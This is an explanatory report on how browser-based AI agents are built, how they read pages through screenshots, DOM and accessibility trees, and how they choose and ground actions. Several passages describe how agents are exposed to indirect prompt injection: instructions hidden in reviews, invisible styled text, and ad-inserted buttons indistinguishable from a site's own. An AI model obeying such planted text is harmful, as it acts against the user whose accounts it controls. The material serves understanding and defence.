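# Browser-based AI agents: the language model, the control of the browser and the access to personal data

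## What a browser agent is and how its parts work together

A browser agent is software that uses a large language model to operate a web browser for a user. A large language model is a program trained on text that produces text in response to text. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as to find and buy a certain pair of shoes for under $50. The software opens pages, reads them, clicks, scrolls and fills in forms until it completes the task or stops without completing it. Many agents work inside accounts where the user is already logged in, so they can read the user's email or order goods in the user's name. Commercial browser agents are new, and Amazon's Nova Act, released on March 31, 2025, was among the earlier ones.

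Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, define a browser agent as the combination of a browser and a model. A good deal of ordinary program code, called the harness, connects the two. Dividing the whole system into four parts makes it easier to see where things go wrong. A page-reading component converts the current web page into a form the model can process. The model chooses the next step, and an action component carries it out in the browser. The fourth part is the personal data the agent can access: logged-in accounts, saved passwords, browsing history, a calendar, and facts the agent has kept from earlier conversations.

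The harness reads pages, carries out actions and applies any fixed rules, such as a list of websites the agent may not open. Personal data also counts as a part because it affects how much harm the agent can do. A model and harness that can do little harm in an empty browser can do a great deal in one that is logged in to a bank account.

Software that only reads pages and answers questions about them falls outside the definition. For that reason, Ukani and colleagues excluded chat assistants such as Brave's Leo and Proton's Lumo, along with a browser called Dia. But Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, names Dia as an example of a browser with a built-in agent, so the boundary is not very reliable.

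### The loop

Harness and model take turns. Ukani and colleagues describe the sequence in four steps:

1. The harness describes the current page to the model. This description, the observation, may be a screenshot, a text version of the page (sometimes drawn from the accessibility tree that browsers keep for screen readers), or both.
2. The model returns an action, such as clicking a link, typing into a box or moving to another address.
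3. The harness executes the action in the browser.
4. The harness either stops or goes back to the first step with whatever page is now on the screen.

The model controls the browser only by writing commands that the harness carries out. In WebArena, a test environment for web agents, the harness numbers the elements on a page. When the model writes a command such as "click [1582]", the harness clicks the element with that number. When the model works from a screenshot, it gives a position on the screen instead.

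This division of labour matters for safety in two ways. The observation is the model's only information about the page, so an error or a trick in it directly affects the model's choice of action. Every action must also pass through the harness before it takes effect, and Iqbal points out that the harness is code, which page content cannot persuade.

The loop can also pause for input from the user. When Ukani and colleagues tested Google's Project Mariner in 2025, it asked the user how to answer a website's cookie banner and sometimes asked for more details before adding a product to the shopping cart.

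### What the browser contributes

When a browser loads a page, it builds a tree of the page's elements called the DOM (Document Object Model). These elements include headings, links, text boxes and buttons, and each kind has fixed functions. A link leads to another address and a form submits the contents of its fields, while a heading can do neither, whatever words it contains. Scripts, the small programs that arrive with a page, can add or change elements at any time, so the tree may change after the harness reads it and before the model answers.

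Browsers tell websites apart by origin, the combination of protocol, domain and port. An online shop and its payment page have different origins if they are on different domains. The same-origin policy stops code from one origin from reading or changing the content of another. Without this rule, a page open in one tab could read the email open in another.

An iframe is a page embedded inside another page, often from a different origin. Examples include advertisements, payment forms, and the booking calendars that reservations companies supply to restaurants. The same-origin policy applies between the frame and the page around it, so a shop's scripts cannot read the card number that a customer types into a payment company's frame.

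Web pages contain far more third-party material than readers tend to expect. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, and a median of 66 third parties per site among the top thousand sites. An element's origin also does not reliably show who wrote it. If a site loads an advertiser's script directly into its own document, anything the script writes there has the site's origin. Iqbal found that the browser's standard attribution credited 58.7% of third-party elements on 1,270 real web pages to the site itself.

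Cookies are small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser and that the browser sends back with later requests to the same site. After a user logs in, a cookie usually serves as proof of the login, and the user does not have to enter the password again during this logged-in session, which continues while the cookie lasts. The cookie does not show whether the user or an agent is controlling the browser, so an agent's click has the same authority as the user's.

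The same-origin policy restricts the scripts on a page, but not a user who reads an address in one tab and types it into a form in another. Nor does it restrict an agent that operates the browser as a user would. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from this freedom to carry information between sites. The way the agent observes a page further weakens the boundary between sites. Iqbal argues that once the harness has flattened a page into a single text or image, the model receives an outside company's advertisement together with the site's own checkout button and has no reliable way to tell who supplied each.

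### One request, step by step

Ukani and colleagues give an example that involves all four parts. A user asks the agent to find the best sushi restaurant nearby, check the calendar and reserve a table for a free time this weekend. The steps below follow one plausible order, but another model might open the calendar first.

The harness first sends the model the request and an observation of an empty tab. The model returns an action that opens a search engine and types a query for sushi in the user's neighbourhood. The neighbourhood is the first piece of personal data the agent uses, and it may come from the conversation, the agent's memory or the device's location. Once the action component submits the query, the search company has the neighbourhood too.

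Over the next several passes, the agent mainly uses its page-reading component. The harness opens restaurant sites and review pages, none of which the user named, and sends their contents to the model, which compares ratings, distances and opening hours. The agent transfers little personal data at this stage. But strangers wrote the reviews, and the model receives their words in the same text as the user's request. When someone places text in a review, or in other content the agent reads, and the model takes it for an instruction, this is called indirect prompt injection.

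The agent can access the calendar in two ways. It can open the calendar's web page, in which case the browser sends the session cookie, the site returns the user's private page, and the harness describes it to the model. The task requires only the gaps in the weekend, but the observation may include everything visible on the page, such as a medical appointment, the names of friends or the address of a party. The agent can also use a connector, which lets it read or change data in a service without going through the service's web page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record a connector for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar on October 27, 2026, which lets ChatGPT check a user's schedule and update events.

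Suppose the model chooses Saturday at seven. It returns a series of actions, which the action component carries out. The component opens the booking page, selects the date and the number of guests, types the user's name and telephone number, and presses the button. If the form sits in an iframe from a reservations company, those details go to that company, which the user may never have heard of. Unlike the earlier actions, the last click changes a record on someone else's server, and closing the tab does not undo that.

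A harness can hold back such a click until the user confirms it, and users can also set this limit in their request. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one of the sample prompts OpenAI published for its Chrome extension, the user asks ChatGPT to complete an event registration form and stop before submitting it.

After the click, the harness describes the page again. If the page shows a confirmation, the model returns a message to the user instead of another action, and the loop ends. The model's only evidence that the table exists is what the page displayed.

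### The forms agents take

Hardly anyone builds a browser from scratch for an AI agent, because browsers run to many millions of lines of code. Developers instead start with Firefox, Chrome, or Chromium, the open-source project that Chrome is built on, and either modify it or attach their software to it. The products differ in where the software attaches and whose machine the browser runs on. Those two choices largely determine which personal data the agent can access.

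Comet, from the search company Perplexity, is a Chromium-based browser with a built-in agent that runs on the user's computer. Ukani and colleagues note that Perplexity intends Comet to replace the user's default browser, whereas people use the other agents in the study only for particular tasks. Someone who adopts Comet fully will therefore do their banking and email in the same browser as the agent. Google instead added an agent, Gemini in Chrome, to a browser that people already use.

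Claude in Chrome, from the AI company Anthropic, is an extension for an existing browser. It sees the current page and can click, type, navigate and fill in forms with the user's existing logins, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. The permissions it requests from Chrome match the parts of an agent fairly closely. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* explains that the "scripting" permission lets Claude read the text of web pages, while "debugger" lets it press buttons, type and take screenshots.

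Such permissions are broad. Those listed in OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, a guide to the extension for its coding agent Codex, include reading and changing all the user's data on all websites, as well as the browsing history from every device on which the user has signed in. In daily use, OpenAI's own software, rather than Chrome, limits this access. By default, it asks the user before it interacts with each new website.

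Browser Use, an open-source product from a startup of the same name, starts a browser and controls it from outside, through the kind of interface that developers use to test and inspect web pages. It can run on the user's machine or in the company's cloud. In 2025, Ukani and colleagues found from the source code that the local version looks for an installed copy of Chrome but opens it with a separate browser profile, so the agent starts without the user's history, saved passwords or logins. If it finds no Chrome, it tries a copy of Chromium.

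Some agents use a browser that runs on the provider's servers in a data centre. Three of the agents in the 2025 study worked this way: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase's Director. The remote browser doesn't have the user's cookies unless someone transfers them or the user logs in again there. The provider's machines hold any session the user opens in it. A remote agent can also keep working while the user's computer is off. OpenAI extended this on September 29, 2026 with what it calls dots, always-on agents that each have a cloud computer and keep working between conversations.

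Ukani and colleagues treat the location of the browser and the location of the model as separate choices, since either can run locally or remotely. When a local browser works with a remote model, everything the harness includes in the observation goes to the model's provider. For example, OpenAI's guide to the Codex extension states that the company stores browser activity that becomes part of the agent's context, which can include page text and screenshots.

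Of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues studied, only Anthropic's Claude Computer Use operated an entire computer, with the browser as one program among others. They ran it in an isolated Linux environment that Anthropic supplies, with Firefox installed. On a person's everyday machine, this kind of agent can also control spreadsheets, chat programs and system settings.

OpenAI now offers several of these forms within one application. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that a user of the ChatGPT desktop app types @ and picks Computer for desktop programs, Browser for a browser inside the app, or Chrome for the user's regular browser and its logins. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the built-in browser for public pages, since it keeps its own cookies and does not use the Chrome profile, and the Chrome extension for tasks that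 need an existing login. A cloud browser is also available for background work. Because the same request can run in a browser with no logins or in one with all of them, depending on a menu choice, a reader who knows only that a test used ChatGPT knows rather little about what the agent could reach.

### Atlas and the products of December 2026

OpenAI also had its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for a while. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced it on October 21, 2025. The first version ran on macOS and let new users import bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history from their old browser. Agent mode, in which ChatGPT operated web pages, was available as a preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

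Atlas lasted less than ten months. In March 2026 OpenAI said that it would combine Atlas, the ChatGPT desktop app and Codex into one application, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, a help page for Atlas users, gave July 9, 2026 as the planned date for announcing Atlas's retirement and August 9 as the day it would stop working. It directed users to the new desktop app for agentic work and to the ChatGPT extension or sidebar for help within Chrome. A later help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, confirms that the browser has been retired and no longer receives updates.

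Users' logins did not transfer to their next browser, so they had to sign in to each website again. OpenAI also told workplace administrators to remind people that cookie and session files are sensitive. These files are sensitive because a site that accepts a cookie as proof of login may accept it from anyone who has the file.

The extension that took over part of Atlas's role began as a tool for Codex. According to Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows*, it could work across several tabs in the background, without taking over the browser as desktop control does. On October 15, 2026, OpenAI upgraded it for all ChatGPT users. Rijo quotes the company's posts on X, which divide the new functions between two modes. In Chat, ChatGPT can look across the open tabs and gather information. In Work, it can control the tabs to send messages, fill out forms or download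 files. By Ukani and colleagues' definition, the extension is a chat assistant in Chat mode and a browser agent in Work mode.

OpenAI announced the upgrade for all ChatGPT plans, but Rijo found it unclear whether tab control works on all of them. International Business Times reported that the extension had about 7 million users in mid-October. The extension also runs in other Chromium-based browsers, including Microsoft Edge, Brave and Opera.

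In December 2026, the main products are Gemini in Chrome and Comet among browsers with a built-in agent, Claude in Chrome and the ChatGPT extension among add-ons, Browser Use for automation from outside the browser, and OpenAI's cloud browser and dots on the provider's side. Claude in Chrome appears in earlier studies as Claude for Chrome. When Ukani and colleagues tested it in 2025, it was a research preview open to some paying subscribers. Its side panel has since become a session of Claude Cowork, which saves conversations and works with the user's connectors. A task can now start in a browser tab and finish in Anthropic's desktop, web or mobile app. The 2025 preview therefore had fewer links to the user's other data than the current product has.

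## How the agent reads a web page

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts what current agents observe into screenshots, structured text and hybrids of the two. Screenshots can also have numbered labels, and text can come from either the DOM or the accessibility tree, so there are five kinds in practice. Each omits different information, which largely determines where the agent gets stuck.

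### Screenshots

The harness takes a screenshot of the part of the page visible in the browser window and sends it to the model, which returns a position on it, such as 640 pixels from the left edge and 300 from the top. The screenshot shows colours, layout and where one panel covers another, but not the addresses behind links or anything below the bottom of the window. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) gives the example of a button further down the page. A vision-based agent may have to scroll and look again before it can select the button, while a text-based agent may already have it in its observation.

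Some things that a user sees on the screen are missing from the screenshot too. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a screenshot-based agent that came second in a competition for finding information on live websites. When a standard dropdown menu opens, the browser draws its list of options outside the page, so the list never appeared in the agent's screenshots. In one task the model clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up. Charts caused a similar problem, because many show their values only while the pointer rests on them. Han added an action that moves the pointer onto the chart before the harness takes the next screenshot.

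The model may also receive a smaller image than the harness captured. The service that ran Han's model shrank screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels to about 1440 by 810. The model gave positions on the small image that were accurate to within a few pixels, but the harness applied them to the full-size page, so every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges.

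Small targets packed closely together are harder for an agent to select. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which reports on a year of running a browser agent for real work, uses the date picker as the standard example. Each day is a cell about 24 pixels wide, with near-identical cells on every side. In October 2025, Vardanyan tested ChatGPT Atlas on date pickers. It often failed to select the right day and sometimes took several minutes. OpenAI had not disclosed how Atlas read pages, but it behaved much like a screenshot-based agent.

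Atlas is no longer available, but newer models still have difficulty with date pickers. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on date and time controls. On average, they completed 59.4% of these tasks from screenshots alone and 76.2% when the harness added the accessibility tree.

### Screenshots with numbered labels

The harness can number the clickable elements so that the model doesn't have to estimate their positions. It finds the elements in the DOM, computes the rectangle each one occupies, and draws numbered rectangles on the screenshot. The model then outputs a command such as "click 5", and the harness looks up element 5. Researchers call this method Set-of-Marks.

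The labels cover part of the page. This matters little when there are only a few buttons, but Vardanyan found that on a date picker the labels overlapped so much that the model could hardly read the image. Vardanyan also tried laying a chessboard grid over the screenshot, with commands such as "click 4x7", but abandoned it because a grid fine enough for 24-pixel buttons hid them.

The harness can only number what it finds in the DOM, and some applications have very little there. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw much of their interface on a canvas, a single page element that scripts paint on, so the browser has no separate element for each spreadsheet cell or shape. Vardanyan treats this as a weakness of screenshots generally, but it seems to apply more to numbered labels, since a model that returns a position does not need an element there. *Agentic Compilation* (2026), which proposes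 a DOM-based method, accepts that agents working from pixels keep an advantage on canvas applications.

### The DOM as text

The harness can also convert the DOM to HTML, the markup language of web pages, and send that to the model. The model then receives the tags, attributes and text of every element, including those further down the page. It receives much less about how the page looks, unless the harness adds style information.

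The main difficulty is the length of the page. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 40,000 to 500,000 tokens for a single page in WorkArena, a set of test tasks on the business platform ServiceNow.

Vardanyan shows where the length comes from with one field of an online form, a text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)". Its HTML runs to more than 100 lines. Most of them are nested containers used for positioning, with class names such as "whsOnd" that mean nothing outside the site's own code. The label is in a separate element, and the text box has an attribute that lists the identifiers of that element and others. Another attribute points in the same way to the message that the field is required. To find out which box takes the weight, the model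 has to follow these references.

The text in the DOM can also differ from the text on the screen. Han found sites that store digits as rarely used characters, which only the site's own font displays as digits. A program that copies the DOM text therefore gets symbols instead of the number a person sees. On one site, these characters made up only 3.5% of a line, but they were the value the task asked for.

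### The accessibility tree

When the browser builds the accessibility tree, it follows those references itself. Vardanyan's form field shrinks to two lines, given here without some of their details:

```
38 heading "Total Weight (kg)"
39 textbox "Total Weight (kg)" focused required
```

The browser has copied the label into the text box's entry. It has dropped the containers and the prompt "Your answer", which the form marks as irrelevant to screen readers. The numbers are element references, which the model uses in its actions.

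The harness usually edits the tree before sending it. *Region4Web* (2026) describes how BrowserGym, a harness that many researchers use, does this. BrowserGym requests the tree through Chrome's developer interface, removes entries without accessible content, and writes each remaining entry on a line with its identifier, role, name and value. Indentation shows which entries sit inside others. BrowserGym also removes unnamed containers, including some that group related items, so a product's name, price and button can end up in one long list with those of every other product. *Region4Web* keeps a container if at least two of its branches hold something visible.

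Even a complete accessibility tree does not follow the layout of the screen, so two items that are next to each other on the page can be far apart in the text the agent reads. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) attributes a loss of spatial relationships to this mismatch.

The tree also depends on the site's developers. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026), a study of mobile-app data, calls it "an artefact of developer diligence". A button that shows only a calendar icon has no name unless a developer supplies one, and without a name the tree shows the model only that there is a button. Vardanyan found such unlabelled buttons in well-known form builders, where they opened date pickers and dropdown menus. Some sites also place a field's help text at the end of the page's code, with nothing to connect it to the field.

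Such faults are common. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, runs an automatic checker over the home pages of the top million websites. According to its *tolerating inaccessibility*, the average number of errors per page rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* reports that 30.6% of these pages had at least one empty button and 51% had a form field without a label. These figures do not measure how often agents fail, because a nameless button may be irrelevant to the task and a field without a label may still have hint text.

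When a site opens a dialog over the page, the tree can list the buttons of both layers. If it doesn't record which layer is on top, the model may choose a button that the dialog covers. HTML may help prevent this error. Enomoto and colleagues gave models HTML that included z-index, the style property that sets which element lies above another, and blocked clicks became rarer for every model they examined. They suspect that the stronger models used z-index to work out what was covered, but they did not test this by removing z-index from the HTML.

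### Hybrids

Vardanyan's own agent combines text and images. The harness sends a new accessibility tree after every action, and the model can request a screenshot when the tree lacks information it needs. When the agent needs exact targets in the image, the harness passes the screenshot to a second model that is better at locating objects. The second model returns a list of clickable areas in the same form as the tree, for example reference 5 with the name "14 November". The main model then picks the date like any other entry.

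*Probe to Act* (2026) also matches DOM elements to screen positions only when the agent needs it, instead of labelling the whole page in advance. Other hybrids send a tree and a screenshot together at every step. The screenshot can add relatively few tokens. In Enomoto and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.1, it raised the input from 6,720 to 7,446 tokens per step, compared with 56,653 for HTML.

An agent that takes screenshots only on request may not catch a tree that is wrong but looks complete, because nothing in particular would prompt the model to request a screenshot.

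### Tests that keep the model the same

Many comparisons of agents change the model and the observation together, so it's hard to tell which made the difference. Guan and colleagues avoided this by running six models through the same harness with three kinds of observation. They built 2,910 short tasks, each about one type of page component, such as a filterable table or a slider. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

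| Model | Accessibility tree and screenshot | Numbered labels | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

The hybrid was best for five of the six models, though its margin over plain screenshots was small for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 did best from screenshots alone, and numbered labels made it worse. Performance from screenshots may improve quickly between model versions. GPT-5 mini completed fewer than half the tasks that way, while its successor, GPT-5.4 mini, completed 77.1%. The model names an element in the first two conditions but gives a position in the third, so part of the difference between conditions may come from how the model acts rather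 than how it reads the page.

Whether GPT-5.4 did better with screenshots also depended on how cluttered the page was, and real shopping and news pages are rarely free of clutter. On pages without clutter, it completed 86.1% of tasks from screenshots and 81.6% with the tree. On moderately cluttered pages, it completed 72.6% from screenshots and 82.3% with the tree. Across all the models, moderate clutter lowered the completion rate by 14.3 percentage points for agents using screenshots and by 0.2 points for agents using the tree.

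Enomoto and colleagues compared two text-only inputs, the accessibility tree and full HTML, on 330 WorkArena tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% with the tree and 73.3% with HTML, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4% and 67.0%. These stronger models improved mainly at filtering and sorting lists and at reading charts. Most weaker models did worse with HTML. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b dropped from 46.4% to 27.6% and more often named elements that did not exist. The usual practice of sending as little text as possible may therefore limit stronger models, although it suits weaker ones.

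Other tests show that images help. When *WebForge* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro only the DOM, without screenshots, the model's score fell from 75.9% to 59.2%. But these tasks require visual understanding, so the drop would probably be smaller on a plain booking form.

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, found the largest gap in the other direction. On unmodified copies of seven consumer websites, agents that received only screenshots scored 21 to 51 points below text-based agents with the same model. But the two groups also used different harnesses, Browser Use for text and BrowserGym for screenshots. GPT-5.4 passed only about 10% of these tasks from screenshots, against 83.8% of the shorter tasks in *ComponentBench*. The images alone probably do not explain so low a score. Han raised an agent's competition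 score from 31 to 57 out of 100 by improving the harness, while keeping the same model (Claude Opus 4.6) and the screenshots.

The newest model in these comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7, dates from April 2026. Some researchers already use screenshots by default. *OS-Omni* (2026), a November test of computer-operating agents, uses only screenshots in its main protocol and keeps the accessibility tree for side experiments. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare administration, found that the tree generally gave better results than screenshots. But it notes that agents often cannot get the tree in real deployments, which is one reason to use screenshots.

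### Cutting long pages down

A busy shop page can produce thousands of entries even in the accessibility tree. In Vardanyan's example, one tree takes 10,000 tokens, so an agent that keeps every tree in its conversation accumulates 200,000 tokens after 20 actions. Vardanyan's harness therefore keeps only the latest tree. If that tree exceeds a set limit, such as 50,000 characters, the harness shortens it before the main model receives it.

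Vardanyan uses a small, cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to select which parts of the tree to keep, because cutting the text off at the limit could remove the checkout button and keep forty similar products. The small model receives the full tree, the user's request and a summary of the steps so far, and returns the ranges of element references to keep. Its instructions are to keep all navigation, forms, buttons and dialogs, and to cut repetitive lists to their first five items. The harness then builds the shorter tree and marks the gaps so that the main model can request a missing range.

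Vardanyan measured the effect on one long task with GPT-5.1 as the main model. The input from each page fell from about 10,000 tokens to between 500 and 1,000. Tool calls, the model's requests to the harness, rose 34%, from 38 to 51, partly because the main model sometimes had to request content that the small model had removed. Total cost still fell by 57%. It fell by less than the token count because the small model had to read the full tree and the main model had to make the extra calls. One task is weak evidence for a general saving, and Vardanyan expects a smaller saving on simpler pages.

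Trimming a page also takes time. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, a second paper by Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), measured how long various trimming methods take on full HTML. One method took 106 seconds per WorkArena page when a large model did the selecting, while an agent that received the whole page took 66 seconds for an entire step. A small model working on an accessibility tree should be much faster, but the trimming still adds a wait before each step.

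The researchers also had a language model write and improve a program that prunes HTML by fixed rules. The program runs in about a tenth of a second and reduces a page to roughly a fifth of its length. On WorkArena, it made the agent's steps 2.2 times faster, but the agent's success rate fell to 84% of its original level.

Trimming is risky because a task may depend on a single detail. The researchers took steps from successful runs and deleted information until the agent failed. In 80% of the 59 WorkArena cases they collected, removing one item, such as the text of a button or the value of a field, was enough to cause failure. Methods that search for words from the user's request are especially risky because the control the agent needs may share no words with the request.

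In their first paper, Enomoto and colleagues found that most models did better when they also received the trees from previous steps, partly because they repeated fewer actions. To reduce the number of tokens, the harness can send only what changed between one tree and the next. With nine earlier steps included, GPT-5.1 completed 58.8% of tasks with either full trees or only the changes, but the changes used 13,670 tokens per step instead of 39,011.

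### Who wrote an element and what it can do

None of the usual observations records who wrote each piece of a page. Iqbal gives an example from a crawl of popular websites, in which an advertiser's script had inserted a button named "Buy Now" into a site's own document. The button's entry in the accessibility tree consists of the role "button" and the name "Buy Now", and the site's own purchase button could have the same entry. But the advertiser's button is inside an advertising link, so clicking it can take the browser to another site. A screenshot might show a border or the word "Ad", but these marks are also page content, and an advertiser can leave them out or imitate something else.

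Adding the origin to each line would not fix this, because the button has the site's own origin. Iqbal found that the browser's standard attribution missed 90.3% of the third-party elements that a user can type into and 92.2% of those that submit a form. Third-party scripts had also changed some of the site's own elements on 65.8% of the pages. INTACT, a system Iqbal built, recovers authorship by recording which script created or changed each element.

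The observation also contains little information about what an element can do. The browser carries out the click, so it must have the information that determines whether the click opens a menu, loads another page or sends a form. The model receives a role and some words, and has to infer the effect from them. Roles are only a rough guide, because a developer can declare any plain container to be a button and use a script to control what happens when someone presses it. The tree also leaves out hidden form fields, although the browser submits their contents with the rest of the form. The model's prediction of what a button does therefore depends heavily on the words beside it, which someone other than the site's owner may have written.

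### Text the user never sees

A text observation comes from the page's structure, while what appears on the screen also depends on style rules. These rules can make a paragraph transparent, too small to read or the same colour as the background, or place it far outside the window. The words remain in the DOM, and if the harness copies them, the model receives them in the same form as the visible text.

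The accessibility tree omits parts of the page that the site has hidden completely, but it normally includes white text on a white background, since colour makes no difference to a screen reader. Some harnesses mark the entries that are on screen. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows a sample tree in which only some entries are marked "visible", and the model receives the unmarked entries too. Products differ in how much hidden text they pass to the model.

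Much off-screen text is harmless and useful. Because the tree covers the whole page, Vardanyan's agent can fill in dozens of fields in a long form with one request, without scrolling. Sites also hide closed menus and extra labels for screen readers, so a harness that removed everything invisible would lose controls the agent needs.

A program has to compare a page's structure with its style to find hidden text. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes one that gets the final style of each piece of text from the browser, including its opacity and whether it is displayed. The prototype looks mainly for transparent and very small text. It does not calculate contrast, so it would probably miss white text on a white background.

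The user can also see things that the model does not, because the page may change during the seconds before the model answers. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes homepage, which first appears normally before an advertisement loads over part of it. If the harness made its observation before the advertisement loaded, the model chooses a target that the advertisement now covers, and the click opens the advertiser's page. A person would see the advertisement appear and could close it before clicking.

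## How the language model chooses the next step

Once the harness has made its observation, the model has to turn it into an action. Its input consists of the user's goal, a history of the steps so far and the observation of the current page. In its simplest form, the decision is a function of these:

```
action = f(goal, history, observation)
```

The function does not always give the same result. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A more exact formula is therefore:

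```
a_t ~ π(a | g, h_t, o_t)
```

Here g is the goal, and h_t, o_t and a_t are the history, observation and action at step t. The policy π gives each possible action a probability, and the sign ~ means "drawn from". Because the action is drawn at random, an agent given the same request and the same page may click different buttons on different runs.

Most current models also write some reasoning before they act. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, trained to operate computers, phones and browsers. The model predicts a thought and an action together. It keeps the last few steps in full in a working memory and short summaries of older steps in an episodic memory.

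The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. If a fact from an earlier page still matters, the harness has to include it in the input again.

### One step of the restaurant booking

Suppose the agent in the restaurant example has read the calendar, chosen a restaurant and set the date on its booking page. The next input might look like this, though a real one would have much longer instructions and many more page elements:

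```
INSTRUCTIONS
  You operate a web browser. Each action takes 3 to 5 seconds.
  Available actions: click, type, scroll, navigate, finish.

GOAL
  Find the best sushi restaurant nearby, check my calendar and
  reserve a table for two at a free time this weekend.

HISTORY
  Step 9   Read the calendar. Free on Saturday from 18:00. Busy on Sunday.
  Step 10  Opened the booking page of Umi Sushi.
  Step 11  Set the date to Saturday and the party size to 2.

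CURRENT PAGE
  20 heading "Reserve a table"
  21 combobox "Date" value="Saturday"
  22 combobox "Guests" value="2"
  23 button "17:30"
  24 button "19:00"
  25 button "21:15"
  26 button "Continue" disabled
```

The model's output could then be the following, in the format that Vardanyan uses:

```
click({
  ref: 24,
  evaluation_previous_goal: "Date and party size are set",
  memory: "Umi Sushi, Saturday, 2 guests, taking the 19:00 table",
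  next_goal: "Press Continue and enter the contact details"
})
```

The model had to combine several pieces of information to produce this output. The history rules out 17:30, and the page offers two later times, 19:00 and 21:15. The input doesn't include the user's preference between them, so the model relied on a guess about when people like to eat. "Continue" is disabled, which suggests that the form needs a time first.

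The harness needs only the action's name and the element reference to carry out the click. The other three fields contain the model's assessment of its last action, information it will need later and its next goal. The harness adds these notes to the history.

The instructions also influence the choice. Vardanyan found that agents given no information about time often worked through a task one small step at a time, even when there was a deadline. When the instructions stated that each call takes three to five seconds, the agents grouped their actions and looked for faster routes. Vardanyan also instructs the model never to repeat an action that has just failed.

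*RunAgent SuperBrowser* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026) describes an agent that divides the choice of the next step among three roles instead of leaving it to one model. An orchestrator first decides whether the request needs a browser, since a question such as the capital of Norway needs only a search. A worker chooses the clicks and keystrokes, up to five at a time. A planner reviews progress every four steps, or whenever the worker signals that it may have finished, and only the planner can declare the task complete. The planner's review gives the agent a second check before it reports success to the user, although a planner that sees the same misleading page as the worker can make the same mistake.

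### Grounding

Besides choosing "the seven o'clock button", the model has to identify it in a form the harness can use, which is called grounding. In the example above, it copied the element reference 24 from the accessibility tree, so it did not have to work out where the button was on the screen.

When the harness numbers the elements on a page, grounding becomes a reading task in which the model finds the right element and copies its number. If a page lists ten products, each with a button named "Add to cart", the model may copy the wrong button's number. If it writes a number that the harness never assigned, the harness can reject the action and report the error.

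When the observation is a screenshot, the model has no list of numbers to copy from and must work out coordinates from the image. A multimodal model, which processes images as well as text, typically cuts the screenshot into small patches. An image encoder converts each patch into numbers that the language model can process alongside the words of the request. The language model has learned from many examples which parts of an image belong to which positions, and it writes the coordinates as ordinary text. In UI-TARS-2, the encoder has 532 million parameters (the values set during training), and the language model has 230 billion, of which it uses 23 billion at a time.

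Any pair of coordinates within the screen is valid, so the harness cannot easily reject a wrong one. A click that lands 20 pixels too low may select the next time slot, and the agent will miss the error unless it detects the difference in the next screenshot.

Many models give positions on a fixed scale instead of in pixels. In Mostafa and Saha's system, the vision model returns the top, left, bottom and right edges of a box on a scale from 0 to 1,000. If it returns 400, 250, 440 and 350 for a screenshot 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the harness multiplies the vertical values by 0.9 and the horizontal values by 1.44. The box then runs from 360 to 504 pixels across and from 360 to 396 pixels down, and its centre is 432 pixels from the left and 378 from the top.

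Models have become much better at finding the right element on a screen. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find a described element in detailed screenshots of professional software. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 92.7% for the model, which was released in September 2026, compared with 76.9% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model still misses about one target in fourteen, and these errors would add up over a long task if the agent could not correct them. However, the elements in this test are small, and a large button on a booking page should be easier to find.

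Some systems use a second model for grounding. Vardanyan's agent does this only when the accessibility tree isn't enough, whereas Mostafa and Saha's does it for every screenshot. A small, cheap vision model draws a labeled box around everything that looks clickable. The main model then chooses a label, as it would choose an element reference. The harness starts the vision model as soon as an action has changed the page, which saves about 0.9 seconds per step.

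The division causes some problems. A filter on a shopping site may have a wide label, "United States", with a small arrow beside it that opens a list of countries. If the vision model draws one box around both, the main model cannot select the arrow alone. Mostafa and Saha's software splits such boxes in two and adds facts from the DOM that may be hard to see in the image, such as whether a menu is already open. If the vision model misses a control, the main model cannot choose it, because the control has no label.

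### Learning from recorded sessions

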